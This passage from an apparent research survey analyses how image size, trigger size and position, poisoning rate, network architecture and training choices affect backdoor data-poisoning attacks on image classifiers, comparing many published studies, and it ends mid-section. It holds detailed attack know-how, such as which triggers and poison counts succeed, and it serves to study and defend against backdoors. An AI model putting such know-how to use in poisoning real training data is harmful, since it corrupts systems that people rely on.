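The usual patch on CIFAR-10 is 3 pixels wide and 3 high. Its share of the picture at the two sizes is

$$\frac{3^2}{32^2} = \frac{9}{1{,}024} \approx 0.88\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{3^2}{224^2} = \frac{9}{50{,}176} \approx 0.018\%$$

A 3×3 patch covers 0.88% of a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 picture. A 224-pixel picture is seven times as wide, so a patch needs to be 21×21 pixels to cover the same share. Zhao and colleagues scaled their patch to 1% of each picture, which made it about 3 pixels wide at the smaller size and 22 at the larger. The patch's relative size therefore can't explain why their attack did so much worse on 224-pixel photographs than on CIFAR-10.

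The share of the picture that a patch covers may not matter much, because a convolutional network scans the picture with small filters, and a 3×3 patch gives those filters the same input however large the rest of the picture is. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) tested patches of several sizes on 224×224 images. The networks were trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give matching inputs similar internal representations, and the attacker altered 0.0025% of the data. Zhao and colleagues also varied the patch size, on 224×224 video frames, and compared the label-consistent attack with their own optimised trigger.

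| Attack | Patch side in pixels | Share of the frame | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learning | 2 | 0.008% | Fails |
| Contrastive learning | 4 | 0.03% | Begins to succeed |
| Contrastive learning | 16 | 0.5% | Clearly better than 4 |
| Contrastive learning | 32 | 2% | No better than 16, perhaps worse |
| Optimised trigger, video | 16 | 0.5% | 61.2% |
| Optimised trigger, video | 20 | 0.8% | 82.2% |
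| Optimised trigger, video | 28 | 1.6% | 93.7% |
| Label-consistent, video | 32 | 2% | Very low |

(Zhao and colleagues print 0.005% as the share for their 16-pixel patch, but it is about 0.5%.)

The 4×4 patch worked while covering a much smaller share of the picture than the standard patch does on CIFAR-10, but covering 2% of the frame wasn't enough for the label-consistent attack on video. A larger patch often helps up to some point, but we can't predict that point from the share of the picture the patch covers.

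### Patch size and poisoning rate

*SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of patch size, with more than 11,000 backdoored models. For the patch attack, the researchers used false labels and altered between 0.5% and 2% of the training images. The patches were squares with sides of 4%, 6% or 8% of the image width, and they varied in colour and position. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and most of their layers stayed frozen during the new training.

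On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned, widening a black corner patch from 6% to 8% of the image width raised the attack's success rate on a ResNet-152 from 40% to over 90%. With the patch in a different corner, the same change raised the rate on GoogLeNet from around 10% to over 80%. On MNIST, the rate on AlexNet stayed near 10% with the two smaller patch sizes but reached as much as 80% with the largest. Abad and colleagues conclude that trigger size matters more than the poisoning rate.

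Within the ranges they tested, this seems right. Widening the patch from 6% to 8% of the image's width increases its area by only 78%, while their highest poisoning rate was four times their lowest. But the poisoning rate seems to matter little mainly when the patch is already large enough for the attack to work. With 8% patches, the rate made almost no difference, whereas with 4% patches, a higher rate sometimes raised success dramatically.

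A patch's position could matter even more than its size. On Tiny-ImageNet, patches in the corners mostly had a success rate near 0%, and the best, a green patch of the largest size, reached only 40%. Patches in the middle worked well. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, small patches usually did worse in the middle. Abad and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because objects in Tiny-ImageNet are often off-centre, so a patch in the middle doesn't cover them.

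The frozen layers may also have made patch size matter more. A network that can't adjust its early layers can't learn a new detector for a tiny patch, so the patch has to be large enough to affect features the network already has.

### Why enlarging an image adds no detail

Abad and colleagues enlarged the images in all three datasets, from 28 to 64 pixels wide for MNIST, 32 to 128 for CIFAR-10, and 64 to 224 for Tiny-ImageNet. They correctly describe their results as covering higher-dimensional images, but an enlarged CIFAR-10 picture is very different from a photograph taken at 128×128 pixels.

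An enlarging program calculates each new pixel from the old ones. If two neighbouring pixels have brightness 100 and 140, a new pixel halfway between them gets 120. In a sharper photograph of the same animal, that spot might show a dark whisker with brightness 60. The original CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers (32×32 pixels in three colours). The enlarged one has 49,152, but the program calculates them all from the original 3,072.

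This probably makes enlarged images easier to backdoor than real photographs of the same size. With ordinary linear enlargement, at least 46,080 independent patterns of pixel changes never occur in the enlarged dataset, apart from rounding. A sharp-edged patch or a pixel-level checkerboard added after the enlargement consists largely of such patterns, so it is extremely strong by the measure $T$, which compares a trigger with natural variation. An attacker who adds the trigger before the enlargement loses this advantage, because the enlargement smooths the trigger along with the rest of the picture.

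Since each dataset appears at only one size, the study can't show whether the enlargement itself changed any success rate.

### The total strength of a whole-image trigger

For a trigger that covers the whole picture, more pixels should help the attacker. Suppose the perturbation bound is $\varepsilon$ and the trigger changes every one of the $n$ pixel values by that amount. Its total strength, measured by the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes), is

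$$\|v\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i^2} = \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

A 32×32 colour image has $n = 3{,}072$ and a 224×224 one has $n = 150{,}528$. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 and a bound of 10/255 on the change to each, the total strength is at most 2.2 for the small image and 15.2 for the large one, which is seven times as much.

With the looser bound of 16/255 on the ImageNet subset, the checkerboard's total strength is 24.3, or 11 times its strength on CIFAR-10. The attack still did worse on the ImageNet subset, so total strength alone is a poor predictor of attack success.

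Higher resolution increases the trigger's L2 norm, but it also increases the natural variation between photographs. If each pixel is replaced by a 7×7 block of identical pixels, in both the photographs and the trigger, the trigger's L2 norm rises sevenfold, but so does the distance between any two photographs. $T$ therefore stays the same, and the trigger is no easier to detect. If instead all the added pixels varied independently, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, $T$ would equal $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}/\sigma$ and would rise sevenfold. Real photographs lie between these cases. Extra pixels make a smooth trigger only a little easier to detect, because neighbouring pixels mostly repeat one another, but they could make a fine alternating pattern much easier to detect.

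This also helps to make sense of Zeng and colleagues' view. Narcissus sets every pixel of its trigger separately, so a 224×224 input gives it 49 times as many values to choose. For a linear classifier with weights $w_i$, the largest change in the score that a bounded trigger can cause is

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|$$

and an optimised trigger can approach this limit by matching the sign of every weight. An arbitrary corner patch can't. More pixels help only if the network actually uses the extra detail, though. If it merely spreads the same weight over 49 copies of each pixel, the sum doesn't change. The Narcissus results don't settle this, because its success rate was lower at 64×64 pixels than at either 32×32 or 224×224, on three very different datasets.

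### Finer detail in real photographs

Yang and colleagues' other explanation for the ImageNet subset is its richer texture. Higher resolution does not necessarily bring richer texture, because neighbouring pixels often differ less in a detailed photograph than in a thumbnail. For example, if the brightness of a soft shadow rises from 60 to 200 over seven pixels, each pixel differs from the next by 20. Shrinking the image sevenfold can turn that gradual rise into a single step of 140 between two neighbours.

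Shrinking a picture of fur or grass can make it smoother, because it averages away hairs and blades that are one pixel wide. Whether a fine trigger is easier to hide at 224 pixels therefore depends on how much of the dataset looks like fur and how much looks like soft shadow. Yang and colleagues could check this by measuring the differences between neighbouring pixels in their two datasets. If the ImageNet subset were smoother, pixel-scale texture couldn't explain why the checkerboard did worse there.

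### Resizing, cropping and pooling

Resizing an image can destroy a pixel-level pattern. In the checkerboard, each 2×2 block contains two pixels brightened by 10 levels and two darkened by 10. Halving the image's width and height by averaging these blocks removes the trigger completely. Halving them by keeping every second pixel in each direction leaves pixels that were all brightened or all darkened, so the checkerboard becomes a uniform change in brightness.

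Yang and colleagues tested several filters that smooth images in a similar way. For each filter, the table gives the success rate and the fraction of the checkerboard's contrast that remains, which is calculated from the filter's weights. A 3×3 average, for example, covers five pixels of one sign and four of the other, so it leaves one ninth of the contrast. The Gaussian blurs all use a 3×3 window, and $\sigma$ is the width of the blur.

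| Filter | Contrast left | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95.72% | 83.76% |
| Gaussian blur, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 33% | 95.97% | 80.26% |
| 3×3 average | 11% | 65.07% | 50.23% |
| Gaussian blur, $\sigma = 2$ | 8% | 0.85% | 9.68% |
| 5×5 average | 4% | 1.18% | 10.53% |
| Gaussian blur, $\sigma = 1$ | 1% | 0.67% | 12.53% |

The attack still works when its pattern loses two thirds of its contrast, but fails once about nine tenths is gone. This threshold is the same for 32-pixel and 224-pixel images, so the attack's success here depends on how fine the pattern is in pixels, not on image size. JPEG compression has a similar effect. At quality settings from 50 to 85, the success rate fell below 1% on both datasets, while at 95 it was 45% on CIFAR-10 and 54% on the ImageNet subset.

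A coarser pattern survives blurring better. With squares of 2×2 pixels, the blur with $\sigma = 1$ leaves about 20% of the contrast instead of 1%. Under that blur, Yang and colleagues' attack had success rates of 71% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on the ImageNet subset, although they also raised the poison counts to 100 and 650. But coarse squares are harder for the network to learn on unfiltered images. Visible triggers are less sensitive to filtering. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), an attacker who controls the whole training process uses a different visible trigger for each image. On CIFAR-10, the success rate stayed between 90% and 100% under smoothing and reduced colour depth, even as clean accuracy fell quickly.

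Cropping mainly affects patch triggers. Suppose the training program cuts a random 196×196 square from each 224×224 picture, and a 21×21 patch sits in the bottom right corner. The square has 841 possible positions, 29 in each direction. Only one keeps the whole patch, and about 48% keep none of it. A trigger that covers the whole picture would survive in every crop. Augmentation that included random cropping and rotation lowered the success rate of Zhao and colleagues' optimised patch on video from 82.2% to 56.3%.

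Augmentation could also explain some of the difficulty of using the checkerboard trigger on the ImageNet subset. Yang and colleagues add the trigger before augmentation, which they describe only as standard. For CIFAR-10, the standard method shifts the picture by a few pixels, which leaves the squares of the checkerboard intact. For ImageNet photographs, it usually cuts out a random part of the picture and resizes it to 224×224. If they did this, the trigger appeared at a different scale and sharpness each time during training, but at one fixed scale in the test. That would make the attack harder even if the resolution and texture of the photographs had no effect.

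Networks also shrink the image internally. A standard ResNet-18 turns a 224×224 input into a 7×7 grid and averages over all 49 positions before choosing a class. The version usually used for 32×32 images averages over 16. A patch that affected only one position would therefore count about a third as much in the standard network. In practice, each position responds to a wide area of the image, so the dilution is probably milder. A trigger that covers the whole image avoids the dilution because it affects every position.

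### Clean-label failures on larger photographs

Several clean-label attacks have failed on ImageNet photographs, which classifiers usually take in at 224×224 pixels. *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) used Imagenette, a subset with ten classes and about 1,000 training images in each. The researchers altered 5% of the training set, or about half of the target class. The label-consistent attack succeeded only 15.0% of the time, even with a 50×50-pixel patch, which covers 5% of a 224×224 image. Random noise over the whole image, with changes of up to 40/255, reached 41.3%. Their own method, which uses a second network to generate a separate trigger for each image, reached 95.5% with changes of up to 25/255 and 99.0% with changes of up to 30/255.

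Luo and colleagues take the 15.0% as a sign that the label-consistent attack may fail at high resolution. But they fine-tuned an already trained network for a single pass over the data, so it saw each altered image only once. Training this short could make the attack fail at any resolution. Turner and colleagues trained their network from scratch over many passes in the original CIFAR-10 experiments. Part of the new method's 99.0% success rate may not come from a backdoor, because Luo and colleagues designed its triggers to mislead the network even before any poisoning.

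Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) report an even clearer failure in *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*. They took 100 random ImageNet classes with 500 training images each and tested clean-label versions of WaNet and ISSBA, two attacks whose triggers differ from image to image. WaNet slightly warps the picture, and ISSBA adds faint noise that encodes a short piece of text. They altered 400 images, or 80% of the target class. On two networks, the attacks succeeded between 0.9% and 2.2% of the time, about as often as random guessing among 100 classes would.

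They attribute this to strong natural features and to the difficulty of learning a trigger that keeps changing, and they have some evidence for both. When they distorted every training image by up to 16/255 to weaken its natural features, a ResNet-18 still classified 65% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 80% without the distortion. When they used one fixed trigger for all images instead of a different one for each, both attacks did better at every poisoning rate they tried, by more than 30 percentage points at low rates such as 1%. The photographs were the same in both cases, so resolution can't account for that difference.

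Both attacks are also weak on enlarged small images when few of them are altered. In Abad and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, with false labels and 0.5% of the images altered, WaNet's success rate never exceeded 12% and ISSBA's never exceeded 50%. But the checkerboard, another clean-label attack, worked on its 224-pixel ImageNet subset. High resolution may make a weak clean-label attack weaker, but it doesn't protect a dataset from clean-label attacks in general.

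### A test of resolution alone

In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) chose CIFAR-10 and Flowers partly to compare small images with larger ones. Flowers contains 4,242 photographs of five kinds of flower at 224×224 pixels. The best triggers on Flowers were black squares, in either a fixed or a random position. On CIFAR-10, the best triggers were the fixed square and a faint wave across the whole image.

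Resolution is only one possible reason for the change in ranking, since the datasets also differ in content, number of classes and size. The triggers are also hard to match across datasets. The square was 22 pixels wide and 22 pixels from the top and left edges, so it doesn't fit on a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image. The researchers must have either enlarged the images or shrunk the square. The wave repeats every 40 pixels, so it completes more than five cycles across a Flowers photograph but less than one across a CIFAR-10 image at its original size.

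None of these studies varies only the resolution of the same photographs, and a brief literature search found no other study that does. The experiment would not be difficult. It could train on the 100-class ImageNet subset at three resolutions, keeping the photographs, target classes and choice of altered images the same.

| Version | Pixels | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 224×224 | Full |
| Shrunk | 32×32 | Reduced |
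| Shrunk, then enlarged | 224×224 | Reduced |

The shrunk and re-enlarged versions contain the same information, so any difference in how easily they are backdoored would come from the number of pixels and how the network handles larger inputs. A difference between the original and re-enlarged versions would come from the detail, since both have the same number of pixels.

The experimenter would add each trigger after all resizing and avoid random rescaling during training. They would test each patch at a fixed size in pixels and again at a fixed share of the picture, and each whole-image trigger with a fixed bound per pixel and again with a fixed L2 norm. Because success can rise steeply over a narrow range of poison counts, they would need to test several counts. They would also need to measure each trigger on an unpoisoned network.

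The competing explanations predict different results. If coverage matters, a 3×3 patch should do worse on the re-enlarged pictures than on the shrunk ones, but a patch scaled to 21×21 should not. If total strength matters, a whole-image trigger should do better on the re-enlarged pictures under the same per-pixel bound, but the gain should disappear when the L2 norms are equal. If fine texture hides the trigger, a pixel-level checkerboard should do much better on the re-enlarged pictures than on the originals.

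## Model architecture and training setup

Most comparisons between datasets so far have used a single kind of network, usually a ResNet-18, so they can't show how much of a dataset's resistance to backdoors comes from its images and how much from the network or its training. If a different network narrows the gap between two datasets, part of that gap was due to the original network.

### Six networks with 20 poisoned images each

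Yang and colleagues trained six networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, each with 20 poisoned checkerboard images. Four are convolutional networks. The other two, ViT-Small and the compact model CCT, are vision transformers, which typically divide the picture into square tiles and learn how strongly each tile should influence the others. They also tried 100 poisoned images for the two transformers.

| Network | Poison count | Clean accuracy | Success rate | Success with a doubled test trigger |
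|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 20 | 95.53% | 98.83% | 99.99% |
| ResNet-18 | 20 | 94.55% | 95.72% | 99.99% |
| VGG16 | 20 | 93.06% | 92.13% | 99.94% |
| MobileNetV3 | 20 | 92.67% | 89.09% | 98.76% |
| CCT | 20 | 88.35% | 50.23% | 89.26% |
| CCT | 100 | 88.38% | 76.06% | 99.89% |
| ViT-Small | 20 | 83.81% | 35.77% | 79.63% |
| ViT-Small | 100 | 83.72% | 53.58% | 94.58% |

The best and worst networks differ by 63 points, about five times the gap between CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset on a ResNet-18. Someone who tested only ViT-Small might have concluded that CIFAR-10 is hard to backdoor.

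With 20 poisoned images, the networks rank in the same order by clean accuracy as by attack success. Yang and colleagues suggest that transformers trained from random weights need more data than CIFAR-10 provides, so they learn both the ordinary classes and the trigger less well. The last column fits this explanation, since doubling the trigger at test time raised success on ViT-Small from 36% to 80%, so the network had learned the pattern, but only weakly.

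The training procedure is a more likely cause than the tiles. Yang and colleagues used the same protocol for all six networks, and a protocol that suits a ResNet-18 may leave a transformer undertrained. The tiles probably aren't the obstacle, because if a tile is an even number of pixels wide, every tile contains the same piece of checkerboard, and one first-layer filter could detect it everywhere.

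### Clean accuracy is a poor predictor

The link between clean accuracy and attack success disappears in Yang and colleagues' other test of architectures. They fine-tuned all the weights of three networks pretrained on the full ImageNet, using the 100-class subset with the usual 520 poisoned images. The table also includes their ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

| Network | Starting point | Clean accuracy | Success rate | Success at 24/255 |
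|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Random weights | 69.94% | 83.76% | 98.14% |
| ResNet-50 | Pretrained | 80.85% | 82.13% | 96.93% |
| Swin-T (transformer) | Pretrained | 80.98% | 79.21% | 91.56% |
| ConvNeXt-S | Pretrained | 83.19% | 84.51% | 97.68% |

The pretrained networks were at least 10 points more accurate than the ResNet-18, but the attack worked about equally well on all four. ResNet-50 and Swin-T had almost identical clean accuracies, and the attack did only 3 points worse on Swin-T, the transformer, or 5 points worse with the stronger test trigger. The transformers' large deficit on CIFAR-10 therefore isn't a fixed property of the architecture.

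The attack's success rate on the ImageNet subset stayed around 80% even on networks that classify its pictures much better than the ResNet-18 does. Poor learning of the ordinary task therefore can't be the main reason the subset is harder to attack than CIFAR-10.

The pretraining data included the 100 classes of the subset, so the networks had probably already learned from clean versions of the poisoned pictures. This should have given the natural content an advantage over the trigger. The attack worked anyway, but the result may not hold for networks pretrained on unrelated photographs.

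### Transformers and convolutional networks after pretraining

*Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2022) found that transformers were at least as vulnerable to backdoors as convolutional networks. The researchers fine-tuned two transformers (ViT and DeiT) and three convolutional networks, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. The attacker altered less than 10% of the training images and gave them false labels. The table shows the success rates of the patch attack.

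| Network | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny-ImageNet | Clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 98.47% | 96.46% | 98.02% | 86.46% |
| DeiT | 97.82% | 95.62% | 95.77% | 87.76% |
| BiT | 97.09% | 94.77% | 96.94% | 80.99% |
| ResNet-18 | 97.17% | 94.33% | 96.16% | 68.67% |
| VGG11 | 96.95% | 91.21% | 88.57% | 61.94% |

Attack success was 8 points lower on Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 with VGG11, but less than half a point lower with ViT, so whether Tiny-ImageNet looks harder to backdoor depends on the network. GTSRB had the lowest success rate on four of the five networks, so its ranking depends less on the model, though the differences are small.

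Clean accuracy also varied little on GTSRB, where all five networks classified between 98.0% and 98.9% of ordinary signs correctly. Attack success rates still ranged from 91% to 96%, and ResNet-18, the most accurate network, had the fourth-highest attack success rate.

With so many poisoned images, most of these attacks are near their maximum success rate. The WaNet attack, which warps the picture, succeeded at least 98% of the time on every network and dataset. These results show that transformers can learn backdoors, but not how many poisoned images they need.

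At lower poisoning rates, transformers seem less vulnerable. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) examined already backdoored ViT-B/16 models from BackdoorBench. When the attacker had altered 1% of the training images, attacks on some of these models succeeded only 40% to 70% of the time. An attack with a smooth, low-frequency trigger succeeded less than 5% of the time on every available model. Undertraining on the ordinary task can't explain these failures, because the same architecture had the highest clean accuracy in BackdoorBench on all four datasets, including 96.56% on CIFAR-10.

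Wu and colleagues compared the success of five attacks on PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN and ConvNeXt-tiny. They didn't include the transformer in this comparison. Blend worked about equally well on all three networks. The patch attack was especially strong on VGG19-BN, but that network was generally the hardest to backdoor with WaNet, ISSBA and BppAttack, which reduces the number of colours in an image.

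They suggest that residual connections, which carry a signal past a layer and add it back afterwards, may amplify a backdoor; VGG19-BN has no such connections. They looked for traces of the backdoor by showing each network equal numbers of clean and triggered images and finding the images that most strongly activated each neuron. They then scored each layer by the highest share of triggered images among any one neuron's top images. These scores closely tracked attack success and varied more across datasets in VGG19-BN than in the other two networks.

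The scores help locate a backdoor but are weak evidence of its cause, because a network that has learned a trigger will contain neurons that respond to it. The three networks also differ in depth, layer design and clean accuracy. Removing the residual connections from one network would be a more convincing test. The patch attack's strength on VGG19-BN also suggests that residual connections don't help every trigger.

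Neither convolutional networks nor transformers are consistently more vulnerable to the hidden-trigger attack. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) altered 600 images of one ImageNet class and retrained only the final layer of each network. On average across ten pairs of source and target classes, the attack succeeded 55.0% of the time on VGG16, 41.8% on ResNet-18 and 34.8% on ResNet-50. On three networks that use attention, the method transformers use to combine image tiles, it succeeded 83.9% of the time on CaiT, 61.4% on ViT-Base and 38.4% on PatchConv. CaiT was the most accurate network and the easiest to backdoor, but PatchConv was the second most accurate and the second hardest to backdoor.

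### Spare capacity

A common explanation for why some models are easier to backdoor is that larger networks have more capacity to learn a trigger alongside their ordinary task. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, formalize this idea for binary classification, with labels $-1$ and $1$.

Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that training can produce, $h^*$ the correct classifier and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of ordinary images. The memorization capacity is the largest number $k$ of separate, nonempty sets of images $X_1, \dots, X_k$ that the model can label arbitrarily without affecting its ordinary answers. For every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, there must be a classifier $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ with

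$$h(x) = b_i \text{ for all } x \in X_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[h(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1$$

For a backdoor, the relevant sets are those an attacker can produce by adding an allowed trigger to images from outside the target class.

Suppose each image has two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$. $x_1$ lies between 1 and 2 in one class and between $-2$ and $-1$ in the other, while $x_2$ is always 0. A classifier that uses the sign of $x_1 + 3x_2$ correctly classifies every ordinary image. A trigger that sets $x_2$ to 1 adds 3 to the score, which makes every negative score positive. The weight on $x_2$ is spare capacity because it doesn't affect the scores of ordinary images. If $x_2$ varied in ordinary images, the same weight would cause errors. For example, the image $(-1, 0.8)$ would get a score of 1.4 and the wrong label.

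Manoj and Blum prove that an attacker can plant a backdoor if the capacity for the allowed triggers is at least 1, and can't if it is 0. For linear classifiers on $d$ pixel values, the capacity is at least $d - s$ when the ordinary images vary in only $s$ independent directions. In the enlarged CIFAR-10 images that Abad and colleagues used, at least 46,080 independent patterns of pixel changes never occur, so the capacity is at least that large for any two classes that a linear classifier can separate with a margin.

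Capacity in this sense depends on the model, the images and the allowed triggers together, so the same network can have plenty of spare capacity on one dataset and none on another.

The theorem doesn't imply that bigger networks are easier to backdoor. It only distinguishes between zero and nonzero capacity, and modern networks probably all have some to spare. Its guarantee also requires more poisoned images for more flexible models. Up to a constant, the number that suffices is

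$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$ is a standard measure of flexibility, $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered images that may escape the target class, and $\delta$ is the chance that the attack fails. The number of clean images doesn't appear, which fits the evidence that the poison count can matter more than the share. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives around 30,000 images before the constant, so it is far too loose to predict the results of real attacks.

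The theorem also assumes false labels and a learner that reaches zero training error. Many learners are more constrained. Manoj and Blum show that if a linear classifier must keep its weights small, enough poisoned data can make it impossible to fit the whole training set with a safe margin, even though the clean data alone would allow it. That failure could alert the victim to the poisoning.

### Backdoor learning curves

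Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, measure how readily a particular model learns a backdoor. They introduce the poisoned images gradually by giving them a weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1 in the training loss:

$$w^*(\beta) = \arg\min_w \; L_{\text{clean}}(w) + \beta L_{\text{poison}}(w) + \lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

The last term is regularisation, a penalty that typically keeps the weights $w$ small, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The backdoor learning curve shows the loss $L$ on triggered test images, with the target class as their label, as $\beta$ rises. A curve that drops early means that the model learns the backdoor easily. The backdoor learning slope summarises the start of the curve:

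$$-\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta}\bigg|_{\beta=0}\right)$$

It lies between $-1$ and $1$, and a value near 0 means that the model barely responds to the poisoned images. The derivative inside it is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta} = -\nabla_w L^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_w L_{\text{poison}}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. From right to left, the factors are the pull of the poisoned images on the weights, how far the weights move in response, and the effect of that movement on triggered test images.

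Regularisation increases $H$, which makes the weights harder to move. Suppose a single weight responds to the trigger and both gradients equal 1. If the clean images contribute 0.1 to $H$ and a weak penalty adds another 0.1, the loss initially falls at a rate of $1/0.2 = 5$, and the slope is 0.87. If the penalty adds 10 instead, the rate is about 0.1 and the slope is 0.06. The same penalty has less effect on the weights for natural features, because thousands of clean images support them.

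$H$ also depends on the images. For a linear model with squared loss and centred data, $H$ is proportional to $\Sigma + \lambda I$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the images and $I$ is the identity matrix. With little regularisation, a trigger is easy to learn if it lies in a direction in which the images vary little, as the measure $T$ also implies. With strong regularisation, $\lambda I$ dominates and that advantage shrinks. The difference in how easy two datasets are to backdoor could therefore be large under one training setting and small under another.

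Cinà and colleagues tested linear and kernel classifiers on pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, with 1,500 training images per pair. For CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, these classifiers used features from a pretrained AlexNet. They also fine-tuned a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 on all ten classes of Imagenette, for 10 or 50 epochs. Backdoors were easier to learn with more poisoned images, larger or more visible triggers, and more complex models. Cinà and colleagues also found a range of settings in which clean accuracy was high but the backdoor didn't work.

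Most of these models are much simpler than the networks in other comparisons. The attack was also unusual because each original class had its own trigger. A given trigger always adds the same amount to a linear model's score, so a single trigger can't push images of both classes to the opposite side.

Truong and colleagues found a similar effect in a deep network. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Flowers, the dataset of five kinds of flower, with a black square as the trigger. One form of regularisation, which changes how the network groups images of the same class in its last hidden layer, reduced average attack success from 82% to 51% and only slightly lowered clean accuracy. Another form, which trains the network on mixtures of images' internal representations, didn't reduce attack success. These averages cover 50 runs per method, so a single unusual run probably doesn't explain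 the difference. Two models can therefore classify ordinary images about equally well but differ greatly in how easily they learn a backdoor.

### The disagreement over AlexNet

AlexNet, an early convolutional network, appears resistant to backdoors in one study and vulnerable in another. Abad and colleagues found it the hardest of four pretrained networks to backdoor with patched, falsely labelled images. When they retrained only its final layer, the attack success rate was near zero. The rate rose when they retrained all three layers of the classifier, which follows the convolutional layers, but it stayed low in most settings.

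*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* reports the opposite for the hidden-trigger attack on CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded in 69% of trials on a variant of AlexNet and in 18% on a ResNet-18.

The results could conflict because the attacks work differently. Abad and colleagues' network had to learn that a visible patch predicts the target class. In the hidden-trigger attack, the poisoned images already produce nearly the same internal signals as triggered ones, so the final layer only has to assign those signals to the target class. This attack depends on how easily small pixel changes can alter the network's internal signals, and AlexNet's may be easier to manipulate than ResNet-18's.

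The attack's success also depends on whether the attacker knows the victim's architecture. When Schwarzschild and colleagues prepared the poisoned images on the AlexNet variant but trained a ResNet-18 on them, the success rate was only 2%. The 18% success rate presumably comes from images prepared for a ResNet-18.

The triggers also differed in size. The hidden-trigger patch was 8×8 pixels on a 32×32 image, or 6.25% of the picture, while Abad and colleagues used patches covering at most 0.64%. They found trigger size especially important for AlexNet. The AlexNets differed too. Schwarzschild and colleagues adapted theirs to small images and trained it on CIFAR-10, whereas Abad and colleagues started with a pretrained version and enlarged the images.

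Abad and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of VGG, the easiest of their four networks to backdoor, to its large capacity, but their training kept most of its weights fixed. In VGG, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, they trained only the final layer and the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal signals. In the standard designs, that is less than a million weights per network, compared with about 55 million in AlexNet's three trainable layers. If the number of trainable weights determined vulnerability, AlexNet should have been the easiest to backdoor.

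Batch normalisation may matter more. The other three networks use it throughout, so each could adjust its response to the patch at many depths, while AlexNet's convolutional layers stayed fixed. Abad and colleagues suggest that dropout could be another cause, though they stress that they aren't sure. Dropout randomly switches off neurons during training and affects AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

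Even in this study, AlexNet didn't resist every backdoor. Small black or white patches in the middle of CIFAR-10 images mostly failed on the other three networks, with success rates around 10%, but succeeded more often on AlexNet. On Tiny-ImageNet, AlexNet classified only 22% of ordinary images correctly, so it may have resisted backdoors there partly because it hadn't learned much at all.

### Three networks on Flowers and CIFAR-10

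Truong and colleagues tested three pretrained networks on two datasets, so we can check whether the size of any gap between the datasets depends on the network. They replaced a tenth of the target class with falsely labelled images and averaged their results over every possible target class. The low-variance trigger is a pattern built from directions in which the training images vary little.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Fixed square | Random square | Wave | Low-variance | Average |
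|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | ResNet-50 | 87–89% | 75% | 64% | 24% | 26% | 47% |
| Flowers | NasNet | 87% | 65% | 58% | 18% | 6% | 37% |
| Flowers | NasNet-Mobile | 81–83% | 33% | 15% | 14% | 12% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 69–74% | 74% | 61% | 90% | 55% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | NasNet | 92–93% | 74% | 53% | 63% | 6% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10 | NasNet-Mobile | 86–87% | 67% | 43% | 79% | 16% | 51% |

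On average, CIFAR-10 was easier to backdoor than Flowers with every network, but the gap was 33 points for NasNet-Mobile and 12 for NasNet. ResNet-50 was the easiest network to backdoor on both datasets. NasNet and NasNet-Mobile swapped places, though they were only 2 points apart on CIFAR-10. For the fixed square alone, ResNet-50's success rate was almost the same on both datasets, while NasNet-Mobile's differed by a factor of two.

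Clean accuracy again gives contradictory answers. The least accurate network was the hardest to backdoor on Flowers and the easiest on CIFAR-10.

Input size may explain why ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is suspiciously low for a pretrained network. Truong and colleagues do not state the input size they used for CIFAR-10, and their square trigger does not fit on the original 32×32 images. A standard ResNet-50 reduces a 32×32 input to a single position before its final layer, compared with a 7×7 grid for a 224×224 input, so input size could affect both clean accuracy and attack success. It could also affect the three networks differently, so the change in their ranking across datasets is weak evidence about the datasets themselves.

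Training stopped when validation accuracy stopped improving, so the number of passes varied too. Averaged over both datasets, ResNet-50 trained for about 15 passes and NasNet-Mobile for 27.

### Augmentation and optimiser

Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced each attack in a setup close to the original, then changed parts of that setup. The table shows the share of trials in which the two backdoor attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10.

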